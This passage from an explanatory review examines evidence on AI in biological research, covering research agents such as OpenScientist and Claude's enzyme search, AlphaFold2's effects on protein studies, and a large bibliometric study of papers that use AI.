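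Human scientists made and tested the designs. Two stood out because they bound a recent variant better and still bound the original virus. The four starting nanobodies provide a comparison, which the leukaemia work lacked, and the two designs improved on them. However, this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the agents rather than their tools. A competent graduate student using the same three programs might have done as well, but the study didn't test this.

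### OpenScientist and the analyst's mistakes

OpenScientist is a free, open-source agent that works on data other people have already collected. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) gave it four main problems. For the first, they gave it records from 325 people in an Alzheimer's study and the grant application that set out how to analyse them. It concluded that one form of the protein tau in the blood was the best single predictor of amyloid deposits in the brain. A separate analysis by humans had reached the same conclusion.

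OpenScientist needed ten runs to reach this result. In early runs, it read empty cells as zeros, so people who had no brain scan result were counted as having no amyloid. It also treated duplicate records as different people and used a cut-off from the literature instead of the study's own. The researchers fixed each problem by rewriting the instructions or cleaning the data. Their abstract says that OpenScientist finished in minutes what would take people weeks or months, but that figure excludes the time spent finding these errors. The researchers could find them because they knew the study well. Someone using the agent on an unfamiliar dataset might miss them.

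Biomni, a similar agent, analysed data from wearable sensors in a case study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Biomni*, 2025). It reported that people's temperature rose after meals by 2.19°C on average, and by 15.56°C in one case. A 15°C rise in body temperature would be fatal, so some of those readings must have another cause, such as a sensor warming up against the skin. Huang and colleagues still present the pattern as a physiological insight.

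OpenScientist's second problem was to predict survival from blood proteins in 500 people. Its model correctly predicted which of two people would die first 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a model using only age and sex. The improvement held when the team split the data in other ways. But the age-and-sex model seems oddly weak for a group aged 18 to 99, in which age alone should predict a good deal. If it is unusually weak, the comparison makes the proteins look more useful than they are. On the third problem, about damaged neurons, OpenScientist produced a possible mechanism that still needs a laboratory test.

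In the fourth demonstration, OpenScientist used data from 99 patients to propose an explanation for how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, gets worse. The team then used it to test the explanation on data from 162 other patients and on a scrambled dataset in which any pattern would be an accident. It found support for its hypotheses in the real data and rejected them in the scrambled data. More studies should include a scrambled-data control, because a system that can explain anything would fail it. Roberts and colleagues also list every query they ran during the testing period and explain how they chose the featured ones, so readers can see what the successes were selected from.

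### Nine hundred and fifty agents and an enzyme

On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic revealed that it had been running a biology laboratory since the spring and that its model Claude had made a discovery there. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues wrote the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria and their viruses have many kinds, and biologists search DNA databases for more because some have become laboratory tools.

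Researchers usually look for new enzyme systems by writing a program that finds relatives of a known enzyme and sorts them by features chosen in advance. The program misses anything odd that those features don't cover, so a person usually looks through the results at the end. Yoon and colleagues had Claude do both the search and the review, across 1.9 billion protein clusters. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) puts the scale at 950 agents and 21 hours. The agents picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

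One candidate was a family of enzymes, which Yoon and colleagues named ART, from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Session records show that an agent noticed the repeats by reading the raw DNA, without a program designed to find them. The researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Data from an infected *Staphylococcus* culture show that the virus makes a lot of RNA from the repeats, in separate pieces, which suggests that the pieces have a function.

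Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) acknowledges that the enzyme system's function is unknown, though the title invites a comparison with CRISPR, the system behind modern gene editing. The company says Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists", who did all the laboratory work.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had already found the pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had been studying the enzymes for four years. Mestre had often used Claude for work and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this. Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

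If Mestre is right about the pattern, this case resembles the Penadés case, in that an AI system reached something that a human team knew but hadn't published. Google's supporters counted the match as a success because Google had presented its work as a test against a known answer, while Anthropic's critics counted it as a failure because Anthropic had claimed to have made a new discovery. A match with independent work makes it more likely that the ART pattern is real, even though it weakens the claim to have found it first.

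### Proteins made to stick

Design tasks are easier to score than discoveries because a lab test can show whether a designed protein binds its target. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed small proteins that bound 14 of 15 targets (eWeek, *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 2026). Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs, or 27%, were binders. Claude used existing design software to make them.

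Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, which removes one source of bias. One of them, Adaptyv Bio, judged that Claude matched or exceeded human experts on many of the tasks. Anthropic says 10% to 15% is typical in the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

In November, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models normally do this job, and here they still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding all five targets. The news site UA.News, citing an article in *Nature*, reported that about 11% of the designs bound.

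The two companies used different targets and methods, so the 27% and the 11% don't show that Claude is the better designer. OpenAI's result is arguably more surprising, since a general-purpose model came close to the typical rate while doing more of the design itself. A fair contest would give both models and a group of human designers the same targets, tools and number of tests. To work as a drug, a design that binds must also do something useful once it is attached, and survive in the body long enough to do it.

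### What counts as an AI discovery

The argument over ART is partly about what counts as a discovery. According to MIT Technology Review, a biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. On this view, the discovery comes when someone works out what the cluster does.

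The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Researchers in Japan noticed its strange repeats in 1987, but others did not show by experiment that they belong to a bacterial immune system until 2007. The first step had some value, yet few people would have called it a revolution at the time. The McGovern Institute describes a human-led search in which Feng Zhang's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found proteins whose genes sit beside regular repeats, mostly in viruses that infect bacteria. The laboratory went on to show that the repeats encode RNA guides, which ART has not yet done.

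Zhang's team also used AI. A language model trained on proteins sorted the team's finds into families, which made the unusual group stand out. The biologists, not the model, got credit for the discovery because they chose the search, recognised that the group was interesting and did the experiments. In the ART project, an agent recognised that the find was interesting. This changed the division of labour, which is why Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, calls the work a major advance, even though the system may have no practical use.

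*The more you automate, the less you see* describes an earlier example, the "Robot Scientist" built by King and colleagues, which proposed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes well before LLMs existed. Unlike Co-Scientist and Robin, it could run its own experiments, but its subject was much narrower, and people had given it a formal model of yeast biology to reason with.

How much AI speeds up discovery depends more on how much work it removes than on who gets the credit. Claude eliminated a long database search, and Co-Scientist shortened a reading list. Researchers still had to do the experiments in both cases, and most of those in the ART case have yet to be done.

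### From one success to a typical result

With one confirmed case, the liver study shows that an LLM's drug suggestions can work. The table shows how many attempts it took to produce the successes that can be counted.

| Demonstration | What the team tested | What worked | Who made the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 kinds of target | 2 | Experts, from a ranked list |
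| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | 5 drugs | 3 | Oncologists, from 30 suggestions |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, no earlier evidence | 3 drugs | 1 | Experts, from a ranked list |
| Virtual Lab, nanobodies | 92 designs | 2 stood out | Agents with specialised models |
| Claude, binding proteins | 1,320 designs | 354 | Claude with existing design software |
| GPT-6.2, binding proteins | Designs for 5 targets | About 11% | GPT-6.2 with specialised models |

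The success rates in the first three rows reflect the experts' choices as much as the software's. Nobody tested the 25 leukaemia drugs that the oncologists passed over. Tests usually cover only the chosen candidates, and here the candidates were chosen twice, first by the software and then by the oncologists.

The table also leaves out every project that failed and went unreported. Suppose a hundred laboratories each test five AI suggestions, and each suggestion has a one-in-five chance of working, no better than the scientists' own ideas. About 67 laboratories will have at least one success. If those 67 publish and the other 33 don't, the literature will contain 67 success stories and no failures, even though the AI has added nothing. This is why OpenScientist's full list of queries is more valuable than another striking result would have been.

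None of these teams ran a whole project both with and without AI, so the average gain in speed can't be estimated from their demonstrations. Most of the demonstrations haven't been independently repeated either. Penadés's own experiments, the second group of myeloma patients and the outside firms' tests of Claude's proteins come closest, but each is a slightly different kind of check.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows what is explored. In these demonstrations, people chose nearly all the questions and tended to choose ones that could be tested quickly. Anthropic itself observes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent AI discoveries come from areas where checking is relatively fast. This is an example of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. Gottweis and colleagues warn that systems like their Co-Scientist could make research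 directions more alike, and add that it reads only open-access papers and sees few negative results. Google DeepMind describes a related trade-off in which agents tuned for caution drift towards what is already known, while agents tuned for originality make more mistakes.

The ART search is the best example of AI broadening what is explored. The agents covered far more of the database than a person could have inspected, and picked out something that no one was looking at, except perhaps researchers in Copenhagen. But a person or an agent still had to cut 3,500 candidates to 20. If that choice favours systems that resemble CRISPR because CRISPR is well known, even a very wide search will end up selecting familiar kinds of systems.

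## AlphaFold as a natural experiment

A laboratory demonstration can show that an AI system produced a good idea, but not what a whole field of biologists would have done without the system. The release of AlphaFold2, a much more accurate successor to the first AlphaFold, offers a way to estimate this. In July 2021 Google DeepMind published predicted structures for several hundred thousand proteins at once. Biologists already had experimental structures for some of these proteins, so those predictions added little. For the rest, the prediction was usually the first detailed structure available. The release therefore created a natural experiment, a comparison made possible by an outside event that affects some subjects of study more than others.

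### Why structures were scarce

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, a team must produce and purify the protein, crystallize it, and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays.

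Any of these steps can fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme to find structures in bulk, produced public structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins, according to Mohnen and Gans (2026) in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. A single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. The first protein structure appeared in 1958 after more than two decades of work, according to Harvard Medicine (2024). Experiments have since produced about 130,000 unique structures, which cover less than 0.1% of proteins with known sequences.

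AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, and it also compares each sequence with related ones in other organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably sit close together in the folded protein. This helps AlphaFold2 predict structures well even when nobody has solved a similar protein's structure by experiment.

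Since 1994, a blind contest had tested prediction programs on structures that were not yet public. The judges treated a score of 90 out of 100 as equivalent to an experimental result. Winning teams rarely averaged above 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60. AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, which surprised most of the field. Few biologists could have changed their plans in advance, which makes AlphaFold2's effects easier to study.

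The July 2021 release covered 365,000 proteins, including almost all human ones. Google DeepMind added 560,000 more that December, and by July 2022 the free database held over 200 million.

### Comparing two changes

A method called difference-in-differences compares how much research changed after 2021 for two groups of proteins, those with an earlier structure and those without. A before-and-after comparison of only the proteins without one could not separate AlphaFold's effect from other possible causes, such as the pandemic. Comparing the two groups only after 2021 would not isolate the effect either, because proteins with structures were already far more popular.

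Here is an invented example.

| Proteins | Papers a year before the release | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an earlier structure | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |
| Without one | 100 | 72 | −28% |

If the second group had followed the first, it would have ended up with 60 papers a year. It has 72, so the estimated effect is

(72 ÷ 100) ÷ (600 ÷ 1,000) − 1 = 0.20,

or a 20% increase relative to the first group, even though both groups lost papers. The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without AlphaFold. Nobody can observe that directly, but if the groups moved in step for several years before the release, the assumption is more believable.

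Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, applied this method to 546,646 proteins in SwissProt, a database whose curators link each protein to the papers that add real knowledge about it. Only 8% of the proteins had an experimental structure before the release. The comparison uses percentages because these proteins had about nine times as many papers each as the others in 2017–2020. AlphaFold's average confidence was almost identical for the two groups (87.8 and 87.5), so the less-studied proteins did not get worse predictions.

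### More research on neglected proteins

Hill and Stein left out papers about structures themselves, to see whether AlphaFold's predictions had affected the rest of biology. Before the release, research on proteins with and without solved structures had followed roughly similar trends. Afterward, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase had reached 35% to 40%.

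One paper in the data shows how a prediction can help. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the previously unsolved structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The team could then propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea.

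As in the invented example, the increase is only relative. Hill and Stein's estimates imply that the number of papers per protein fell by about 39% for solved proteins and by 23% to 29% for unsolved ones. The most likely reason is that curators take time to add recent papers, so the fall is weak evidence of how much biologists published. But the delay could also distort the comparison, because curators skip redundant papers and a new paper on a famous protein is more likely to look redundant. If a backlog makes curators more selective, the database could show a shift towards neglected proteins that did not happen in laboratories.

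A second comparison partly answers this concern. The AlphaFold database has no predictions for the smallest proteins, so Hill and Stein compared unsolved proteins just under the size cutoff with slightly larger ones that did get predictions. Research on the larger ones grew much more. The direction of the effect is reassuring, but the estimate of its size is almost useless because the plausible range for 2024 runs from a doubling to a 200-fold increase.

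The main result hardly changes when Hill and Stein add proteins from the COVID-19 virus. The increase shrinks to between 7% and 17% if they count a protein as solved when even a distant relative (30% similar in sequence) had a known structure.

AlphaFold may not have caused all of the increase in research on unsolved proteins. By 2024, papers on these proteins were about 50% more likely than papers on solved ones to cite AlphaFold, which is consistent with it having an effect. But only about 2% of all the papers cited it. If AlphaFold caused the full 35% increase, about a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins would not exist without it, roughly ten times the share that cites it. Many biologists probably look up a prediction without citing AlphaFold, and others may be following up papers that used one, but some of the increase could still have another cause.

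### Experiments continued at the same rate

Hill and Stein found that the rate of new experimental structures barely changed after AlphaFold's release, though it should have fallen if AlphaFold could replace experiments. They counted 61,638 new structures between 2017 and early 2024, after removing near-duplicates. More than 60% of those submitted near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so laboratories were not simply finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing the results at about the same rate.

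Habit may be part of the reason, since people who spent years learning crystallography may want to keep doing it. But the predictions also contain errors and leave a lot out. A comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues, cited by Hill and Stein, found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts one default shape for a protein, while a drug designer may need to know how that shape changes when a particular molecule attaches.

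Structural biologists also use AlphaFold in their experiments. An X-ray pattern doesn't contain enough information to give a protein's structure directly, so most teams start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit their data. This method, called molecular replacement, used to be difficult when nobody had solved a similar protein. Teams can now start from a predicted structure instead.

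Before AlphaFold's release, teams were about 40 percentage points more likely to use molecular replacement for proteins with a solved relative than for those without one. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. Among structures solved by molecular replacement with a named starting model, over half of those without a solved relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of the others. So AlphaFold probably saved these teams time on one step. They still had to grow the crystals, which may be why the field as a whole didn't produce more structures.

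### Early drug research

Hill and Stein also looked for an effect on early drug development in ChEMBL, a database of experiments that test whether a molecule affects a protein. They found no sign that experiments up to 2024 had shifted towards the proteins with newly predicted structures.

The result is too imprecise to show that there was no effect. The central estimate is a 2% relative increase, but the margin of error runs from about a 22% fall to about a 34% rise. The data therefore can't rule out that drug research shifted as much as basic research did. ChEMBL also omits most of what companies test privately.

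A US government programme estimates that up to 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. So if there really has been no shift, it isn't because all the good targets already had structures. Hill and Stein think the missing step is showing that the proteins matter in disease. Companies usually won't screen thousands of molecules against a protein until someone has done this, and a structure alone isn't enough to show it. Papers on how the previously unsolved proteins relate to disease did increase, mostly from 2023 onwards, so drug research may follow.

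### Scientists who adopted AlphaFold

Studies of individual scientists seem to contradict the flat total. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, compared researchers and laboratories whose papers built on AlphaFold2 with others in structural biology. The adopters submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures. Individual adopters published only 2.5% more papers and laboratories only 5.1% more, and the laboratory figure is only marginally significant.

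Google DeepMind supported this study. The Innovation Growth Lab, where Ampudia Vicente and Richardson work, says it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report. That is better than letting the company run the analysis, though a funder can still influence which questions get asked. Google DeepMind calls the study independent and describes its result as an increase of over 40% in "novel experimental protein structures". In the study, the 45% to 49% increase is in all experimental structures, and their novelty is a separate finding.

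The economist Zhengyi Yu made a different comparison in *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (2026), between structural biologists and life scientists in other fields, regardless of who had adopted AlphaFold2. The structural biologists did not publish more papers overall, but their new projects received 10% more citations and they published 4% more in high-impact journals. According to Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, an early version from 2024 also found no increase in papers, and it found 8% more citations for adopters.

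### How a flat total fits with busier adopters

Part of the answer is that a large gain among adopters can add little to the whole field's output. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the structures submitted in 2024 were linked to papers citing AlphaFold2. If adopters produced that 20.5%, and AlphaFold had raised their output by 47%, they would have produced about 14% of the 2024 total without it. AlphaFold would then have raised the whole field's output by only about 7%. The gain would have been smaller in 2022, when fewer people had adopted it. An increase of that size could easily go undetected in quarterly figures that fluctuate, and Hill and Stein do describe the rate as possibly slightly higher.

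Even 7% is probably too high an estimate of AlphaFold's effect, because it includes the whole difference between adopters and others. Some of that difference is likely to be a selection effect, meaning that more productive scientists were more likely to adopt the tool. Yu found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use AlphaFold2 successfully in their research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched adopters with scientists who had similar earlier careers, but acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in resources or plans. For example, a laboratory with new crystals to analyse has an obvious reason to try AlphaFold, and would have submitted more structures that year anyway.

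The study's comparison group supports this suspicion about paper output. Scientists who built on other recent advances in structural biology mostly had similar increases, which suggests that people who take up new methods tend to publish more, whatever the method. AlphaFold's adopters did better on structures than adopters of the other methods, so selection explains that result less fully.

Adopters may also have displaced other scientists. For example, ten laboratories might each solve ten structures a year. If two adopt AlphaFold and rise to 15, while the other eight lose funding or targets to them and fall to 8.75, the total stays at 100. Adopters would then produce 71% more than non-adopters, although their own output rose by only 50%. None of these studies directly measures displacement, and a modest true gain among a minority of scientists would be enough to explain the figures without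 it.

Differences in counting have only a limited effect on the trend. Hill and Stein count a batch of near-identical structures from the same team as one, so a laboratory that submitted the same protein with fifty different drug molecules would add little to their total. Together with their other exclusions, this removes more than a third of the submissions, but the unfiltered total shows much the same trend, so the filtering can't have hidden a large increase.

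### Whether structural biologists explored further

Biologists could change which proteins they study even if the number of experiments stays steady. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that AlphaFold adopters' structures were less like known ones. The structures also had lower resolution, which is common with difficult proteins.

Sun and colleagues studied the field as a whole. They grouped proteins with at least 70% of their sequence in common and called a structure novel if nobody had solved a member of its group more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the decline had continued. The change occurred mainly among proteins with confident predictions and in papers that cited AlphaFold, which makes coincidence less likely, though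 the decline might have stopped anyway.

They also found that attention to understudied human genes, which had been declining in other research that uses structures, steadied after 2021. They estimate that it ended up 3.24 points higher than it would have been if the old trend had continued. Their list of understudied genes builds on Stoeger and colleagues' work on ignored genes.

Mohnen and Gans reach a much less positive conclusion about AlphaFold2's effect on experiments. They compared proteins by "coverage", the share of a protein's amino acids that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently. For a fully covered protein, submissions of new structures rose by 41%, nearly all from further work on proteins that already had a structure. These follow-up submissions rose by 64%, while first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. First structures were more often of proteins similar to solved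 ones, and structures with entirely new folds became less common.

Their 41% increase is relative to poorly covered proteins, so it doesn't contradict Hill and Stein's flat total. It could appear if teams moved from poorly covered proteins to well-covered ones without doing more experiments. The disagreement with Sun and colleagues is harder to resolve, but some of it may come from how novelty is defined. Sun and colleagues can count a protein as novel even if it shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one, whereas Mohnen and Gans would place that protein in a well-explored area. Both could be right if experimenters are solving more proteins that are new but not very different from those already solved.

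The follow-up work is often valuable because much of it shows a protein in a different shape or attached to another molecule, which AlphaFold2 predicts less well. Mohnen and Gans worry more about the training data for future AI. Experimental structures become training data, but a laboratory gets little credit for solving the kind of protein that would most improve the next model, one unlike those already solved. If few laboratories solve such proteins, later models will predict familiar proteins in great detail but remain weak on the rest.

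Structural experiments could stay near known proteins while other biological research extends to less-studied ones. A laboratory studying fertilisation no longer has to wait for a crystallographer to determine the structure of an obscure sperm protein before working on it. AlphaFold's prediction may be good enough to suggest an experiment, and the crystallographer can instead work on a question that AlphaFold can't answer.

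### Whether other AI tools would have the same effect

AlphaFold2 is easier to study than most AI, for reasons that also make it unusual. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Hill and Stein's work, calls its release "one of the most discrete and well-defined AI shocks" in any scientific field. Protein folding was a clearly stated problem with an agreed way to score the answers. Structural biologists had also spent fifty years filling the public archive that supplied the training data, and journals had required them to contribute since the 1990s. Few questions in biology have either advantage. For example, there is no comparable archive of correct explanations for why a disease gets worse.

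AlphaFold's effect may also be unusual in its direction. Sun and colleagues propose comparing the chance of success with and without a tool, for familiar and unfamiliar subjects. In an invented example, a project on a familiar protein has a 40% chance of success and is worth 1, while one on a neglected protein has a 5% chance but is worth 8. Each has an expected value of 0.4, so a scientist has no reason to prefer either. If a tool raises the chances to 60% and 15%, the values become 0.6 and 1.2, and the neglected protein is the better choice. If it raises them to 60% and 6% instead, the values become 0.6 and 0.48, and the familiar protein is the better choice.

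Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold2 belongs to the first kind because it adds most where biologists knew least. Their example of the second kind is molecular replacement before AlphaFold, which helped only with relatives of solved proteins. A gene-ranking tool that relies on published annotations would probably also be of the second kind, so the streetlight model would fit it better than it fits AlphaFold. AlphaFold may also be an exception to the narrowing that a large study of publications found among papers using AI.

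The way Google DeepMind released the predictions probably mattered as well. It made predicted structures for nearly every known protein freely available, so a biologist who came across an obscure protein could look it up. If it had published only the software, many laboratories would have run it on the proteins they were already studying. An LLM that answers questions one at a time depends much more on what people think to ask.

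## What millions of papers show about topics and output

AlphaFold is one tool, so its effects may not hold for AI in general. In the largest study of AI's effects across the natural sciences, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025. They concluded that AI helps the scientists who use it but narrows science. The benefits look much smaller in a comparison of scientists with similar early careers. The study found narrowing in AI papers as a group, which doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower.

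### Finding the AI papers

The papers come from OpenAlex, a free database, and cover six fields. Biology has 18.4 million papers and medicine 24.3 million, with some in both, so at least 60% of the total is biomedical. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study scientists who use AI, not those who develop it.

They trained a small language model, BERT, on papers from AI journals and conferences, and had it flag papers in the six fields whose titles and abstracts suggested that the scientists had used AI. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts on each, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels on a measure called F1. This combines precision (the share of flagged papers that really use AI) with recall (the share of real AI papers that the model flags):

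F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The model for identifying AI papers scored 0.92 and 0.89 on the two batches of biology papers, and 0.94 and 0.91 on the two medical batches. A model would score 0.875 if seven of every eight papers it flagged were AI papers and it found seven of every eight AI papers.

The model probably makes more mistakes on the full database than these scores suggest. If 0.75% of papers use AI, 1,320 random papers would include only about ten AI papers, so the test set almost certainly had a much higher share. When AI papers are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the papers flagged. If the model wrongly flagged just 0.2% of the other 41 million papers, it would produce about 82,000 false alarms, more than a quarter of everything flagged.

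The model also misses papers that mention AI only in the main text. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) compared abstracts with full texts for about 348,000 articles in *PLOS One*. In medicine, it found AI methods in 4.5% of full texts but only 1.5% of abstracts. In the life sciences, the figures were 7.1% and 1.6%. Hao and colleagues' "non-AI" group therefore probably includes many papers that used AI, such as those whose authors looked up an AlphaFold prediction. Random labelling errors make two groups look more alike, so they are more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

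Many of the methods the study counts as AI are old. The most common across the whole period include support vector machines, a standard tool for sorting data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Even among papers from 2025, LLMs ranked third in both biology and medicine, behind image-recognition networks and support vector machines. The study therefore mostly covers software that classifies images and measurements, and provides little evidence about chatbots or research agents. Hao and colleagues found the same patterns in papers published since 2023, but they describe that result as preliminary.

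### Three times as many papers

Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Each AI paper also gets about twice as many citations a year as other papers.

Most of the gap in output seems to be a selection effect. In the career analysis, a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing a single AI paper, and people who write more papers have more chances to do that. Suppose every paper had a 1% chance of involving AI. A scientist with 3 papers would have a 3% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 100 papers would have a 63% chance. AI users would look far more productive even if AI had no effect on anyone's output.

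In the supplement to their preprint, Hao and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They matched 11,019 scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.6% more papers and receiving 24.5% more citations. Hao and colleagues attribute this remaining difference to AI, but it could also come from better-equipped laboratories or faster-growing fields, which the matching doesn't cover. The 9.6% gain in papers is far smaller than a threefold gain and much closer to the 2.5% that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found for individual scientists who adopted AlphaFold.

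Junior scientists who used AI first led a project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for others. Part of this gap may arise because AI users mostly started their careers recently, and someone who started in 2012 can't yet have taken 20 years to lead a project.

AI papers also have 1.33 fewer authors on average. Most of the difference is in junior scientists, who average 1.99 per paper, compared with 2.89 on other papers. AI may be doing some of the work that junior scientists used to do, but a project based on existing data would need fewer people than a laboratory project anyway.

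### How the study measured breadth

To compare topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same field and found the centre of each batch:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n,

where pᵢ is the embedding of paper i and n is the number of papers. The knowledge extent is the distance from that centre to the farthest paper in the batch:

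knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖.

They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the medians. Across the six fields, the knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller. It was also smaller in biology and in medicine separately, though the paper shows those two results as charts and gives a percentage only for the fields combined. When the team divided the fields into more than 200 subfields, AI papers had a smaller extent in over 70% of them. (Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) links the result to a sample of 10,000 papers, but that sample was only for an illustration.)

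Knowledge extent depends entirely on the farthest paper, which can be misleading. Here are two invented batches of five papers.

| Batch | Distances from the centre | Knowledge extent | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 10 | 10 | 4.4 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

Batch A has the larger extent, although four of its five papers are close to the centre. Repeating the draw 1,000 times reduces the role of luck, but the result still depends on the paper farthest from the centre in each batch, which the database could have filed under the wrong subject. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem in their analysis of medical papers by using the average distance.

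Hao and colleagues' second measure, entropy, is therefore important. It shows how evenly papers are spread:

entropy = −(s₁ log₂ s₁ + s₂ log₂ s₂ + …),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of papers in each area. If four areas each have a quarter of the papers, the entropy is 2. If one area has 70% and the others 10% each, it falls to about 1.36. AI papers had lower entropy in all six fields. Every paper counts towards this measure, so one outlier can't explain the result. AI papers really do cluster more closely than other papers, at least in their embeddings.

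AI papers may cluster partly because they share vocabulary. The embeddings come from titles and abstracts, the same text the model used to identify AI papers. Two abstracts that describe training a neural network share many words, even if one is about kidneys and the other about wheat. Any group of papers chosen for a shared method might look narrower than the rest. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology when they studied citations. The same comparison for knowledge extent would help show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

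### Narrower papers and a narrower field

The paper's abstract claims that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* goes slightly further by adding the word "overall". The study did not measure this. It compared the knowledge extent of AI papers with that of other papers, not science with AI to science without it, and knowledge extent is a distance, not a count of topics.

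AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without narrowing the field as a whole. If other papers reach a distance of 10 from a shared centre and AI papers reach 9.5, the two groups together still reach 10. AI papers could even widen the field. For example, if other papers ran from −10 to 10 along a line of topics and AI papers ran from 3 to 22, the AI papers would cover a slightly smaller range (19 rather than 20), but the combined range would be 32.

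AI papers are also too few to make a large difference by themselves. Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 3.8% of the 2024 health-science papers that reported any method. If the average distance from the centre were 10 for other papers and 9.5 for AI papers, the overall average would be about 9.98, or 0.2% lower than without the AI papers.

AI could narrow the field by much more than that only if it changed what other scientists study, for example by drawing money and staff away from subjects where it works badly. This could be happening, and the effect could grow as AI spreads. The share of biology papers that use AI rose about 52-fold between 1980 and 2025. But Hao and colleagues don't test for this displacement, and they acknowledge that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between AI and its apparent effects.

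Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between knowledge extent, or the breadth of topics covered, and either citations or disruption. A work's disruption score is high when later papers cite it without also citing the older work behind it. Hao and colleagues conclude that variety does no harm. The result also gives no evidence that variety helps, although average citations are a poor way to detect the rare discovery that a wide search might produce.

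### Follow-up papers that don't cite each other

Hao and colleagues also looked at what happens after a paper appears. Follow-on engagement measures how often the papers that cite the same work also cite each other. If n papers cite a work and there are k citations among them, then

follow-on engagement = k ÷ [n(n − 1) ÷ 2].

Ten citing papers could have up to 45 citations among them, so nine would give an engagement score of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers, or about seven citations instead of nine in this example. It was lower in every field, including biology and medicine. Hao and colleagues see this as a warning sign, because scientists in an emerging field usually respond to each other's work. The pattern they see around AI papers is more like a star, with many papers citing a famous one but not each other.

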